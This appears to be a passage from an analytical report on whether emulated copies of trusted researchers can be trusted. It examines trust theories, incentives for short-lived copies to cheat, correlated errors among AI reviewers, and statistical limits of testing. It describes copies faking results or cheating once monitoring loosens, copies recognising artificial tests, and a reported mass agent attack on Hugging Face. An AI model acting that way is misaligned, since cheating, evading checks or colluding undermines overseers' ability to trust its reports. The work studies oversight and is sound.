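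On Hardin's account, a laboratory has no ground for trusting a copy that it will delete after one task, however closely the copy resembles the researcher, because the copy has no continuing relationship with the laboratory to value. The copy is in the same position as Trifonov in Hardin's example, who kept the lieutenant colonel's money when the colonel's posting was ending. The trust can pass only if the copy expects to go on working at the laboratory, or cares about the researcher's relationship with it as she does.

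Jones thinks the concept of trustworthiness should pick out something that people can do and rivers can't, namely notice that somebody is counting on them and treat this as a reason to act. On her account, A is trustworthy with respect to B in some area of life if A is competent in that area and would take the fact that B is counting on A as a compelling reason to act. Other considerations can outweigh a compelling reason, but not easily. A may respond this way out of friendship or professional conscience, but not out of fear, because a frightened employee loses his reason to act when he learns that nobody will punish him this time.

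One objection is that people can respond in this way only if they know somebody is counting on them, and Baier thought we often trust people who don't know we do. *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) argues that responsiveness accounts, as political theorists use them, don't distinguish trust from reliance.

Jones says that trustworthiness is a disposition, which a person can have even if nobody ever calls on it. A copy of the disposition is therefore as trustworthy as the original, even if it will be deleted in an hour. But the copy must still work out who is counting on it and for what. Jones notes that a willing person who keeps misjudging this is untrustworthy, because she either meddles or fails to do what others expected of her. The researcher learned over years of meetings which of her manager's requests mattered to him. A copy that gets its instructions as a queue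 of written tasks may not be able to tell which ones matter.

The philosopher Philip Pettit bases trustworthiness on a humbler motive, the wish for other people's good opinion. If I openly rely on you, I show that I think well of you, and you would lose my good opinion by letting me down. But people can satisfy this wish by only seeming reliable. Jones groups Pettit with Hardin because both base trustworthiness on a motive that might be thought to undermine it.

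On Pettit's account, whether trust passes to a copy depends on who sees the copy's work and whom they credit for it. A copy that wants the good opinion of the researcher's manager can earn it within an afternoon, so a short life doesn't remove this motive as it removes the one in Hardin's account. However, the researcher gets the praise if the manager talks about the copy's work as hers, and nobody thinks better or worse of the copy for notes that nobody reads.

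Katherine Hawley's theory of trust leaves motives out. She says that to trust people to do something is to believe they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a man who depends on a colleague for lunch. If the colleague has made no commitment, he is only relying on the colleague. But if they regularly eat together, and he says how much he looks forward to lunch when the colleague describes tomorrow's plans, he can reasonably expect an apology if no lunch appears.

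Andrew Kirton objects that we sometimes trust people to break their commitments. His example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is an enlisted sailor struggling in the water after his ship sank. The sailor trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. He felt betrayed when the rescuers saved the officers first.

Two people can have the same character when only one of them has promised a report by Friday, so copying a person's character doesn't copy their commitments. On Hawley's account, the copy remembers making the researcher's promises but didn't make them. It can make promises of its own, and Hawley allows that a role can give it commitments, even unwelcome ones. Until it has some, it is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, because on her view both trust and distrust presuppose a commitment.

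The table applies each account to three cases.

| Account of trustworthiness | Exact copy that stays in the job | Exact copy deleted after one task | Imitator that acts like her for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baier: good will | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardin: encapsulated interest | Yes | No | Only if the relationship serves some interest it has |
| Jones: responding to being counted on | Yes | Yes | No |
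| Pettit: wish for good opinion | Yes, where people notice its work | Yes, where people notice its work | No |
| Hawley: meeting commitments | Once it has commitments | Once it has commitments | The same, if software can have commitments |

Baier and Jones locate trustworthiness mainly in the person, so a good enough copy of the researcher has it too. For Hardin and Hawley it depends on her relationship with somebody else, which a laboratory can't reproduce by copying her. The dispute is still open, and Shemmer (2024), in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, lists among the unsettled questions whether a trustworthy person must care directly about the one who trusts her, and whether her motive must come from realising that she is trusted.

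A developer doesn't have to settle this. Each account describes something that may have kept the researcher honest, and it is more useful to ask which of these things did.

### Responsibility without a past

Several philosophers connect trust with responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Richard Holton holds that when we trust somebody, we treat her as responsible for what she does and are ready to feel betrayed. A new copy has not yet done anything, so it is unclear whether anyone could blame it for its first report.

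Philosophers have discussed such beings in thought experiments, including David Zimmerman in *Born Yesterday*. Alfred Mele imagines adults who have never acted because they have only just come into existence. He compares two kinds of requirement that a theory of responsibility might impose. A positive one would require responsible agents to have a certain kind of history, such as one in which they formed their values through their own choices, while a negative one would only rule out certain histories, such as brainwashing. Other philosophers think responsibility depends only on what the agent is like now.

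Under a positive requirement, an exact emulation of the researcher isn't responsible for its first report, because she made the thirty years of choices it remembers. Presumably it becomes responsible gradually as it makes its own choices. This is awkward for a developer who wants to delete copies before experience changes their values, because those copies may never become responsible.

Under a negative requirement, the copy is responsible from the start unless somebody has tampered with it. A developer who has adjusted the copy to accept its shutdown calmly, or to be more willing to please, may have given it the kind of history that excuses people from blame. The more a developer engineers a copy's loyalty, the more sense it makes to blame the developer rather than the copy for what the copy does.

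It seems silly to blame a day-old person, but that intuition may not settle the matter. In *On the Importance of History for Responsible Agency*, Vargas works from the view that a good theory of responsibility will have to depart from common sense in places. *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) argues that we can be responsible for actions we didn't perform, and that even if each agent lasted only a few seconds, we would still be responsible for most of our past actions. If so, a copy could be answerable for what an earlier run promised, and the researcher might be answerable for some of what her copy does.

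### When honesty pays

Hardin's account has a simple mathematical form, which economists use for repeated dealings. Suppose that working with the laboratory is worth v to the researcher in each period, over and above her next best option. She could gain g by cheating once, but the laboratory would find out and never deal with her again. Let d be the weight she gives to the next period compared with this one, including her doubts about whether there will be one. If she stays honest, what she keeps is worth

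v·d + v·d² + v·d³ + … = v · d/(1 − d)

so honesty pays if

g ≤ v · d/(1 − d)

With d = 0.9, the limit is 9v. If the job is worth $2,000 a month more to her than the alternative, she gains nothing by taking a bribe of less than $18,000 to bury a result. With d = 0.8, the limit falls to 4v, or $8,000.

If the laboratory will delete a copy after its task, d is 0 and so is the limit. Any gain then makes cheating worthwhile, even though the copy reasons exactly as she does. If a copy will run for six months, its reason not to cheat weakens each month. The limit is about 3.7v, or $7,400, in the first month, when five months remain. It falls to $1,800 in the fifth month and zero in the sixth. If the laboratory and the copy are both purely calculating, the laboratory won't trust the copy even at the start. It won't trust the copy in the last month, so the copy has nothing to lose by cheating in the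 fifth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

An unannounced end avoids this. If there is always a one in ten chance that the current month is the last, and the copy otherwise cares about later months as much as the current one, d stays at 0.9 and the limit stays at 9v.

A short-lived copy also has less to gain from cheating, because a promotion or a prize is no use to it if it will be gone next week. If it does cheat, it is most likely to do so for something that will outlast it, such as money for the children it remembers or the victory of a cause it believes in.

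All of this matters only if the original was honest because it was in her interest. A researcher who would report a failed run on her last day, with nobody watching, isn't comparing g with anything, and neither is her copy. But we can seldom tell from her record which sort of person she is. Hardin (2004) observes that people in a small, close society may cooperate both from moral commitment and to avoid sanctions, so that their cooperation is "over-determined". A research field is often that kind of society, so her clean record doesn't show that her conscience would have been enough on its own.

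The best evidence would come from times when the researcher's behavior had little effect on her future. Somebody vetting her could ask how she behaved in the month before she left her last job, or how carefully she reviews papers when the reviews are anonymous. Most careers include a few such times, but ordinary references probably contain little about them.

People differ in how they respond to monitoring. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues ran a field experiment at a company whose employees phoned the public to ask for donations. Callers earned more for reporting more pledges, which gave them a reason to invent some, so the company called back a sample of donors to check. The researchers varied how closely the company appeared to be monitoring. A significant fraction of callers behaved as what economists call "rational cheaters" and cheated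 more when monitoring appeared looser. A substantial proportion didn't react to the change. How callers responded was related to how they thought the company treated them in general.

The callers had small sums at stake, and nobody had picked them for their integrity, so the proportions are weak evidence about vetted researchers. The same split probably exists among researchers, though. The Dutch misconduct survey supports this, since people who expected reviewers to catch them reported less misconduct. A faithful copy of a rational cheater will cheat once the checks stop, and vetting the original will not have revealed this. The finding about treatment suggests that even if the original never needed watching, a copy that thinks the laboratory has deceived or exploited it might start to behave like the rational cheaters.

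### Colleagues who can answer for their work

Science depends heavily on trust. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that researchers who divide up their work can't each have all the evidence for what they jointly know. He later called the trustworthiness of such a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". Levy (2022), in *In Trust We Trust*, notes that Hardwig was impressed by physics papers with 99 authors, and that the paper reporting the Higgs boson had more than 5,000. Levy says that a scientist who did nothing but check other people's work would still get through only a tiny part of what she relies on.

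Levy also tells the story of an anthropology professor who posted anonymously on Twitter. In July 2020 a neuroscientist, BethAnn McLaughlin, announced that the professor had died of COVID-19, and soon had to admit that she had invented the professor. Many people had disagreed with the professor's opinions, but few had doubted the ordinary things she said about her job. Some of them later blamed themselves for missing the warning signs. Levy thinks they behaved reasonably, because science would lose more from general suspicion than it loses to the occasional fraud.

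If Levy is right, readers who get a report in a respected researcher's voice will reasonably believe its routine statements, such as the number of runs, and won't notice if a copy guessed that number. The duty to be careful then falls on whoever circulates the report. In the Twitter case, that was a person others could blame by name.

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that AI undermines the accountability that trust between scientists depends on. Scientists often lack the expertise to check a collaborator's work, even if they have the time. Instead, they trust people who can take responsibility for it, and they support that trust with training, peer review and records that others can inspect. They also use instruments they don't understand, which is acceptable, on the view Koskinen describes, as long as someone trustworthy understands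 the instrument and answers for it. But many AI systems are so fast and complex that nobody can fully grasp how they reach their results. Koskinen argues that such a system can't take responsibility for its results, and that nobody else is in a position to take it fully.

The argument applies to an imitator much as it does to any other language model. A working emulation would be different, since it could be ashamed of a careless analysis and could explain itself to a committee about as well as the original. It would at least be a candidate for the trust Koskinen has in mind, though the doubts about agents with no past would still apply.

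Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen asks for too much understanding. A father is commonly liable for what his three-year-old breaks, even though he sometimes doesn't fully understand the child's behaviour and the child's brain is more complex than any existing AI. Researchers don't fully understand their own thinking either, and the reasons they give are often rationalisations after the event. If responsibility required full understanding, nobody could take responsibility even for their own results. Peters proposes a weaker condition, that someone can design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. Developers can do this, and in his view Koskinen's argument risks excusing them from responsibility.

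Peters seems right that responsibility doesn't require full understanding. The father's liability ensures that somebody pays for the broken window and gives him a reason to watch the child, but it doesn't make the child's account more believable. A laboratory that relies on a copy's report needs to know whether the report is true, and that takes the other half of Peters's condition, monitoring and reliability.

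Peters compares the checks on AI with the checks on scientists, and argues that the two may not differ much. One difference matters for copies. Many checks on scientists work partly by threat, because a retraction or a misconduct inquiry can end a career, and this prevents a good deal of bad work. A copy with no career has nothing to lose from a retraction, so the same checks can only detect its bad work. Peters grants that the outside constraints on AI may not yet be as thorough as those on scientists. He wants AI developers and scientists to agree on how to document and audit the systems that science uses.

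Peters also points out that nobody cares where a hypothesis came from if others can test it. A copy that only suggests experiments needs far less trust than one that reports results or decides when a problem is solved.

### Letting somebody else answer for the copy

The simplest substitute is for the original to sign the copy's work. She still has a career, so the repeated-dealing condition applies to her even if d is 0 for the copy, and readers know whom to blame. Heads of laboratories already sign for students in much this way. (A researcher who died for her emulation can't, of course.)

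Her signature is only as reliable as the checking behind it. Suppose the copy produces 30 reports a week and she needs a day to examine one properly, so she examines five at random. If three of the 30 contain a serious fault, she has about a 43% chance of finding at least one that week and about a 90% chance over four such weeks. She will probably learn within a month that something is wrong, but by then she may have signed ten or more faulty reports. If she is honest, she will want to sign only the reports she has read, although the laboratory will want her to sign them all.

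A laboratory could also make the copy itself accountable. It could explain the job, let the copy refuse, and ask for its promise, which would partly meet Baier's and Hawley's conditions. It could save the copy after each task and run it again only if an audit finds the work honest. If the copy wants to run again, and expects that a clean audit will lead to another run nine times in ten, d is back to 0.9. This arrangement gives the copy a reason to please the auditors, which is the same as a reason to be honest only if the auditors are good. It gives no incentive to a copy that doesn't mind being deleted, which would need a better reason to be honest.

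The remaining substitute is to make the developer pay for harm the copy causes. A company usually expects to exist next year, so it has something to lose, unlike the copy. Suppose an extra check on a copy's conclusions costs $2,000 and cuts the chance of a faulty one from 5% to 1%. If a fault does $1 million of damage and courts would make the company pay half the time, the check saves it 0.04 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $20,000 on average. A sensible company would therefore run the check even if it doesn't understand how the copy thinks.

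Liability works badly for the largest harms, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose another check, costing $100,000, would lower the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in a million. The check is worth $1 million to society as a whole, but it would save a company with $10 billion in assets only $10,000 on average, even if a court were certain to find against the company. The company therefore has no financial reason to make the check. Clymer's simulated researchers would be deciding whether to hand the rest of AI development to another system. If they got that wrong, damages afterwards might be useless, so the laws or contracts governing the decision would have to require the checks beforehand.

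## What happens when many copies of one researcher do the work?

A laboratory will be tempted to have copies of a researcher check each other's work, since they cost little and a hundred of them can read a report overnight. But the copies are likely to make the same mistakes and so miss them when checking. People trust a scientific field more than any one of its members partly because the members make different mistakes. A chemist who relies on a faulty instrument will sooner or later disagree with a chemist who uses a different one, which wouldn't happen if every chemist were a copy of the same person.

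### What a hundred copies are worth

Suppose several researchers estimate the same quantity, such as how often a safety test gives a false alarm, and somebody averages their answers. Let s² be the variance of one researcher's error, and let r be the correlation between any two researchers' errors. If they err independently, r is 0, and if they always err together by the same amount, r is 1. The sum of n errors has variance n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s², because each researcher's error varies and each pair's errors vary together. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

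s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If n estimates have equal variance and the correlation between any two is r, their average has r + (1 − r)/n times the variance of a single estimate. Adding more estimates shrinks only the second term. With r = 0, averaging a hundred estimates cuts the variance to a hundredth. With r = 0.6, the average still has 0.6 + 0.4/100 = 0.604 of the original variance, so a hundred copies reduce variance only as much as 1/0.604, or about 1.66, independent people would. Five copies already match about 1.5 independent people, and no number of copies can match more than 1/r, which is about 1.67 here.

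Voting has the same limit. Suppose eleven reviewers judge whether results are sound, and each is right 80% of the time. If they err independently, the majority is right about 99% of the time, but if they share every error, it is right 80% of the time. Suppose instead that all eleven misjudge the same tenth of the results and err independently on the rest, with each still right 80% of the time overall. The majority is then right about 90% of the time, and adding reviewers who misjudge the same tenth won't raise it above 90%.

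Nobody appears to have measured r for copies of one researcher, but several kinds of evidence give an idea of it.

### Asking the same person again

Two runs of a copy are a bit like two answers from the same person. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight factual questions and later, without warning, asked them again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess, especially when the guesses were three weeks apart.

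*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) found only a small gain from averaging one person's repeated guesses. In three successive years, a Dutch casino chain invited visitors to guess how many small objects were in a large champagne glass, for a prize of €100,000. Many people entered several times, and the data included about 1.2 million guesses. Averaging an unlimited number of guesses by one person would be about as accurate as averaging 1.6 to 2.1 guesses by different people, or about 1.5 without the effect of players learning as they went. Averaging a player's own guesses removes the noise from one guess to the next but not the player's personal bias. The variance of that bias across players was about twice the variance of the noise, so r in the formula was about two thirds.

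Averaging a player's two guesses helped more when more time passed between them. When players entered both guesses at once, the correlation between them was above 0.8 and averaging reduced the squared error by 16% to 18%. When more than five weeks separated the guesses, the correlation fell to about 0.5 and the reduction rose to about 30%. A copy restarted from the same saved state has had no time to forget anything, so its runs are probably more like guesses entered at once.

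The crowd was biased too. In 2015 the geometric mean (the usual average for estimates of this kind) of more than 400,000 guesses at a number of casino chips was 86% too high. Judging a research plan is very different from counting chips, but researchers also share errors with everyone else in their field, and copies of a researcher inherit those errors as well as the personal ones.

### Programs that fail together

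Engineers have tried to make software more reliable by having several teams independently write the same program and taking a vote among their outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system, and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 test cases, and then all 27 ran on the same million cases.

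Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which isn't always true when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a line. The faults behind the joint failures that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities.

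Even people who work separately make some of the same mistakes, because the hard parts of a problem are hard for everybody. But their mistakes differed enough that at most eight of the 27 programs failed on any one case, so a majority vote would have been right every time. Twenty-seven copies of the worst program would have failed together on 9,656 cases.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are trying the method again now that language models have made programs easy to write. Whether it works will depend on how much the models' mistakes differ.

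### Different models, same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models and harder questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

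In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for how often two accurate models would agree by chance. They find this concerning because people will rely more on AI reviewers as mistakes get harder to find.

Later results suggest the problem persists. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. Separate runs of one model varied independently around that model's average, so averaging them removed the variation. But the averages were still wrong, and different models'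 averages were wrong in the same direction on the same questions.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula above to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 × 1/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A majority of nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while fewer than one such question would be expected if the judges were independent.

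| Whose errors | Correlation r | Most that any number could be worth (1/r) |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters, as cited in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.1 to 0.3 | 3 to 10 people |
| Judges from seven model families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Small models making rough estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | 0.60 to 0.69 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| One person's repeated guesses (van Dolder and van den Assem) | 0.64 to 0.68 | 1.5 to 1.6 |
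| Forecasting models from three companies (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.3 |

The tasks differ, so small differences between the rows mean little. Ambiguous questions or a wrong answer key may explain some of the models' correlation, but in the test of rough estimates only about 5.5% of the questions had suspect answers, and removing them changed little. The models tested were all different, whereas copies of one researcher share a model and a record, so their r is probably at the upper end of this range or above it.

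### A copy reviews a copy

A reviewer can catch a mistake only if she wouldn't make the same one while reviewing. The researcher in the earlier example makes serious mistakes in 2% of her analyses, and review by careful colleagues cuts this to 0.2%. If a copy of her did the review instead, and 60% of her mistakes came from something she believes or habitually overlooks, the copy would miss all of those and one in ten of the others. That would let through 64% of the mistakes, leaving serious mistakes in about 1.3% of all analyses. Adding a second copy would lower this only to 1.2%, while a second round of review by independent colleagues would lower their 0.2% to 0.02%.

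Review by a copy is still useful because a fresh run that hasn't just spent six hours on the analysis will often notice slips, such as a wrong column in a spreadsheet. But if the researcher has always misunderstood a statistical test, the copy will misunderstand it too and won't notice the error.

The reviewer may also be too lenient. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks wrong answers as right when it would have given the same answers. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen scored 41% and the Llama 51%.

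Having the copies argue doesn't give them new evidence. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three GPT-5.5 Chat agents, acting as a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert, discuss whether a given text supported a claim. The second round mostly repeated the first. Ji then tried to improve the agents' instructions, but the panel misjudged the same 49 of 120 test claims under every version. The panel did better than a single agent on two of six benchmarks and worse on one, but the single agent ran on a smaller model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discussion.

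### When a rare lapse happens everywhere at once

More copies mean more lapses in total, and r decides whether the lapses come one at a time. Suppose that 1,000 copies of the researcher who cheats on 1 tempting project in 1,000 all face such a project on the same day. If one copy lapses, the chance that any other given copy also lapses is

p + r(1 − p)

where p is 0.001. With r = 0 this is 0.1%, so a lapsing copy is surrounded by honest ones who may report it. With r = 0.6 it is about 60%, and roughly 600 of the other 999 would be lapsing too. The honest colleagues on whom the laboratory relied for reports would mostly be gone.

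Copies share triggers as well as weaknesses. A manager may send them all the same message, one flaw in the scoring system may tempt them all, or they may all learn at the same time that the laboratory is going to switch them off. An argument that persuades one copy that a rule doesn't apply today will probably persuade the others, since they think alike. The nearest real case is the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined, according to an August 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The parallel is only partial, because those agents could talk to one another.

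A good record is weak evidence that the copies won't all lapse at once. If they did so on 1 day in 1,000, they would still have a 78% chance of getting through a year of 250 working days without a lapse. A laboratory would also struggle to show by testing that its copies fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments can't establish independence for programs that must almost never fail, because joint failures are too rare to observe.

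### Do copies of different people count as different people?

A developer might copy ten researchers instead of one and run all ten imitators on the same base model. If each imitator matched its original exactly, their errors would differ as much as the originals' errors do. But where an imitator doesn't match its original, the base model determines what it does instead, and is likely to do so in much the same way for all ten.

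Suppose the base model accounts for 40% of the variance in a copy's errors, the researcher's record for 20%, and chance for the rest. The errors of two copies of the same researcher then correlate at 0.6, and those of copies of two different researchers at 0.4. A hundred copies of one researcher are equivalent to about 1.7 independent people, and copies of a hundred different researchers to about 2.5, so the developer would gain the equivalent of less than one independent person by vetting 99 more people.

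Those shares are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. The closest evidence is a study of writing style and popularity, *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026). It simulated a social network of 20 to 40 agents, each with a persona based on the biography and posts of a real AI agent, and rotated the personas across five open models. From word use alone, a classifier identified which model had written a text 92% of the time. It identified which of 43 personas had written it 33% of the time, against 2% by chance. The study also averaged the style of each pairing of model and persona. For 92% of pairings, the closest match in style was the same model with a different persona.

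The base model also mattered more than the persona for how many comments a post attracted. With four models in the network, the model explained 32% of the variation and the persona 6%. These figures don't directly measure errors, and a short description in an agent's instructions is a much weaker influence than training on years of somebody's work. But the study does show that a persona can come through clearly in the text while the base model has a stronger effect.

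*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) reports a case a little closer to judgment. Two characters running on the same model gave feedback on a friend's weak novel, and their advice was much the same even though they sounded quite different. In *More Is Not More* (2026), agents with different personas discussed a social question and settled on nearly the same explanation, beginning with childhood and moving on to the media. If imitators behave like this, ten copies of a researcher in a meeting would sound like different people but reach the conclusion that one copy would have reached alone. That would be worse than if they all sounded alike, because listeners would take the agreement as evidence.

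### What would help, and what it costs

The simplest ways to make copies differ do little to help. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), increasing the randomness of some of a model's answers neither helped nor hurt. Small models were less accurate when they debated with assigned personas than without them, though varied personas reduced accuracy less than similar ones.

Copying several originals helps more if the imitators are faithful, but the laboratory has to vet every original, and it will presumably know each additional person less well than the last. Suppose each vetted researcher has a 5% chance of being untrustworthy, independently of the others. With five originals, the chance that at least one is untrustworthy is about 23%, but the chance that three or more are is only about 0.1%. Using several originals is therefore safer than using one if a dangerous step requires copies of a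 majority of them to cooperate, but riskier if any single copy can do the damage alone.

Using several base models can reduce errors that remain even when the copies imitate different researchers. But a developer probably has one base model that imitates best, and a copy built on another will differ more from the researcher, not only in its mistakes. The gain is also limited. Three models with errors correlated at 0.77 are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones, and Kim and Goel's findings suggest that the gain shrinks as models improve. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) treats models' errors as partly caused by a common factor, so a somewhat weaker model can be the better addition if it depends less on that factor.

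Voting may be the wrong way to use several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, so voting discarded some correct answers. A laboratory would do better to treat disagreement as a reason to investigate, preferably by running an experiment, since the result doesn't depend on the copies' opinions, although a copy may have designed the experiment badly.

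Outside human reviewers add the most per person. Suppose one equally good researcher, whose errors are independent of the copies' errors, joins the hundred copies worth 1.7 people. With the best weighting, the group is then worth 2.7 people, a larger gain than an unlimited number of further copies could provide. But this requires giving her opinion about 38% of the weight. If the laboratory simply averages all 101 opinions, hers gets 1% and nearly all the benefit is lost. A manager who sees a hundred reports against one may find it hard to give hers more weight.

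An outsider can also read only a small part of what the copies produce. She should spend some of her time on a random sample of the reports that every copy approved, not just on the cases where the copies disagree, because the nine judges in Kohli's test were wrong on about 9% of the questions on which they were unanimous.

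## What could tests show about a particular copy?

A developer can test a copy before relying on it, and can also test the original while she is alive. The developer writes up a decision that neither has seen, such as whether an odd result justifies delaying a paper, and puts it to the original first and then to the copy. Unlike the decisions in her record, a new one can't have been in the copy's training data.

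Even an exact copy wouldn't agree with the researcher every time, because she doesn't always agree with herself. This is why Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, scored their interview-based simulations of 1,052 Americans against each person's agreement with their own answers two weeks later. On a standard survey of social attitudes, the simulations of 2024 reached 85% of this yardstick, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*. (Other summaries give 83% or 86%.)

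Park and colleagues have since repeated the test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5.

| Where the answers came from | Agreement with the person | Share of the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model given only demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Smaller model given the same, and trained on other people's answers to the test questions | 75.2% | 95% |
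| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Always giving the most common answer scores 75% on the same yardstick without any knowledge of the person, so a score of 85% is less impressive than it sounds. A developer testing a copy of a researcher needs a similar baseline, perhaps the answers that most of the researcher's colleagues would give.

A high score can also be misleading. Suppose that when the researcher sees a certain kind of result, she carries on alone 80% of the time and asks a colleague the other 20%. Her answers on two occasions agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and an exact copy would agree with her equally often. A copy that always carries on alone would agree with her 80% of the time and score 80/68 = 118%, though it never asks a colleague. The developer therefore has to put each question to the copy several times and check that its answers vary as much as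 hers do.

In Park and colleagues' economic games, which people played for real money, the interviews and surveys didn't make the simulations more accurate. The average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 with demographic facts alone, compared with 0.21 for people's own choices when they played again. The simulations also tended to choose closer to the highest-earning option than people did. That bias is a problem if the developer chose the researcher because she gives things up for her principles.

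### Is it her, or anyone like her?

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement*, 2026) reconstructed 12 behavioural studies using simulated survey respondents. In earlier work these simulations had reached about 88% of the yardstick. In the reconstructed studies, they could reproduce average human effects but revealed little about which individuals differed from the average. Wang and colleagues point out that shuffling the simulated answers among the respondents would leave the averages unchanged. Newer models and more information about each person improved some measures but did not reliably fix the problem.

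A developer can apply the idea of shuffling by also scoring the copy against someone else. If the copy agrees with the researcher on 74% of decisions and with a colleague of hers on 73%, it has mostly learned how people in her field decide. With 200 decisions, each figure is uncertain by about six points either way, so the difference would have to be much larger to be evidence that the copy had learned something specific to her.

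Asking colleagues whether the copy seems like her is a weaker test. Du, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TwinVoice*, gave models samples of a person's past messages or speech and asked them to pick that person's real reply from four options. On a subset that human judges also tried, the judges' majority vote was right 66% of the time and GPT-5 was right 60%. The researcher's friends would do better than these judges but would probably still accept some replies she would never have given. Du and colleagues also found that models copied vocabulary and opinions better than tone and memories. They cite a test in which models grew less accurate as they predicted longer chains of a person's actions, so the developer should compare whole projects as well as single decisions.

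### Counting clean trials

A few hundred comparisons can reveal common differences between the copy and the original. The developer also wants to know how often the copy does something much worse, such as faking a result. Suppose it does so with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a copy has a small probability p of failing on each independent trial, the chance that it passes n trials without a failure is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n clean trials, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

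If a copy doesn't cheat in 3,000 trials, the developer can be 95% confident that it cheats in fewer than 1 in 1,000, the rate we assumed earlier for a very good researcher. A copy that cheats at that rate still has a 5% chance of passing every trial, and one that cheats half as often has a 22% chance. If the true rate is just under 1 in 1,000, the developer should expect about ten instances of cheating in 10,000 tempting projects. To be 95% confident that the chance of any cheating in those projects is below 1%, the developer would need about three million trials without cheating, or 300 for every real project.

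The original researcher has never faced such a test. If she has resisted 30 temptations in her career, the same calculation rules out only a failure rate above about 10%, so a copy with 3,000 clean trials has the longer record. But an employer judging her can also draw on long experience of how consistent people are.

The researcher can't judge thousands of trials herself, because 3,000 decisions at an hour each would take her 75 working weeks. Most of the trials must therefore test for failures that a program can recognise, such as deleting a log. The copy could pass all of these trials and still have worse judgment than she does.

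Many trials may also provide only as much evidence as a few. If the developer writes 30 situations and rewords each one 100 times, and the copy's behaviour depends only on the situation, the 3,000 trials provide only as much evidence as 30, and the limit is again about 10%.

### Do the trials resemble the work?

The 3/n limit applies only to situations like those in the trials. If one task in 100,000 is a decision about which system should take over AI development, a random sample of 3,000 tasks has only a 3% chance of including one. The developer therefore has to construct such cases, and the copy may notice that they are artificial.

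Clymer suggests a more realistic test for AI researchers, in which the developer removes two years of AI research from a model's training data and then asks the model to make progress on the same problems. For a copy, the developer could also compare the result with what the original did in those years. Clymer expects the cost to limit developers to a few such tests. If a copy completed five of them without misconduct, the developer could rule out only failure rates above 45% with 95% confidence (using the exact formula, because the 3/n shortcut is too crude for so few trials).

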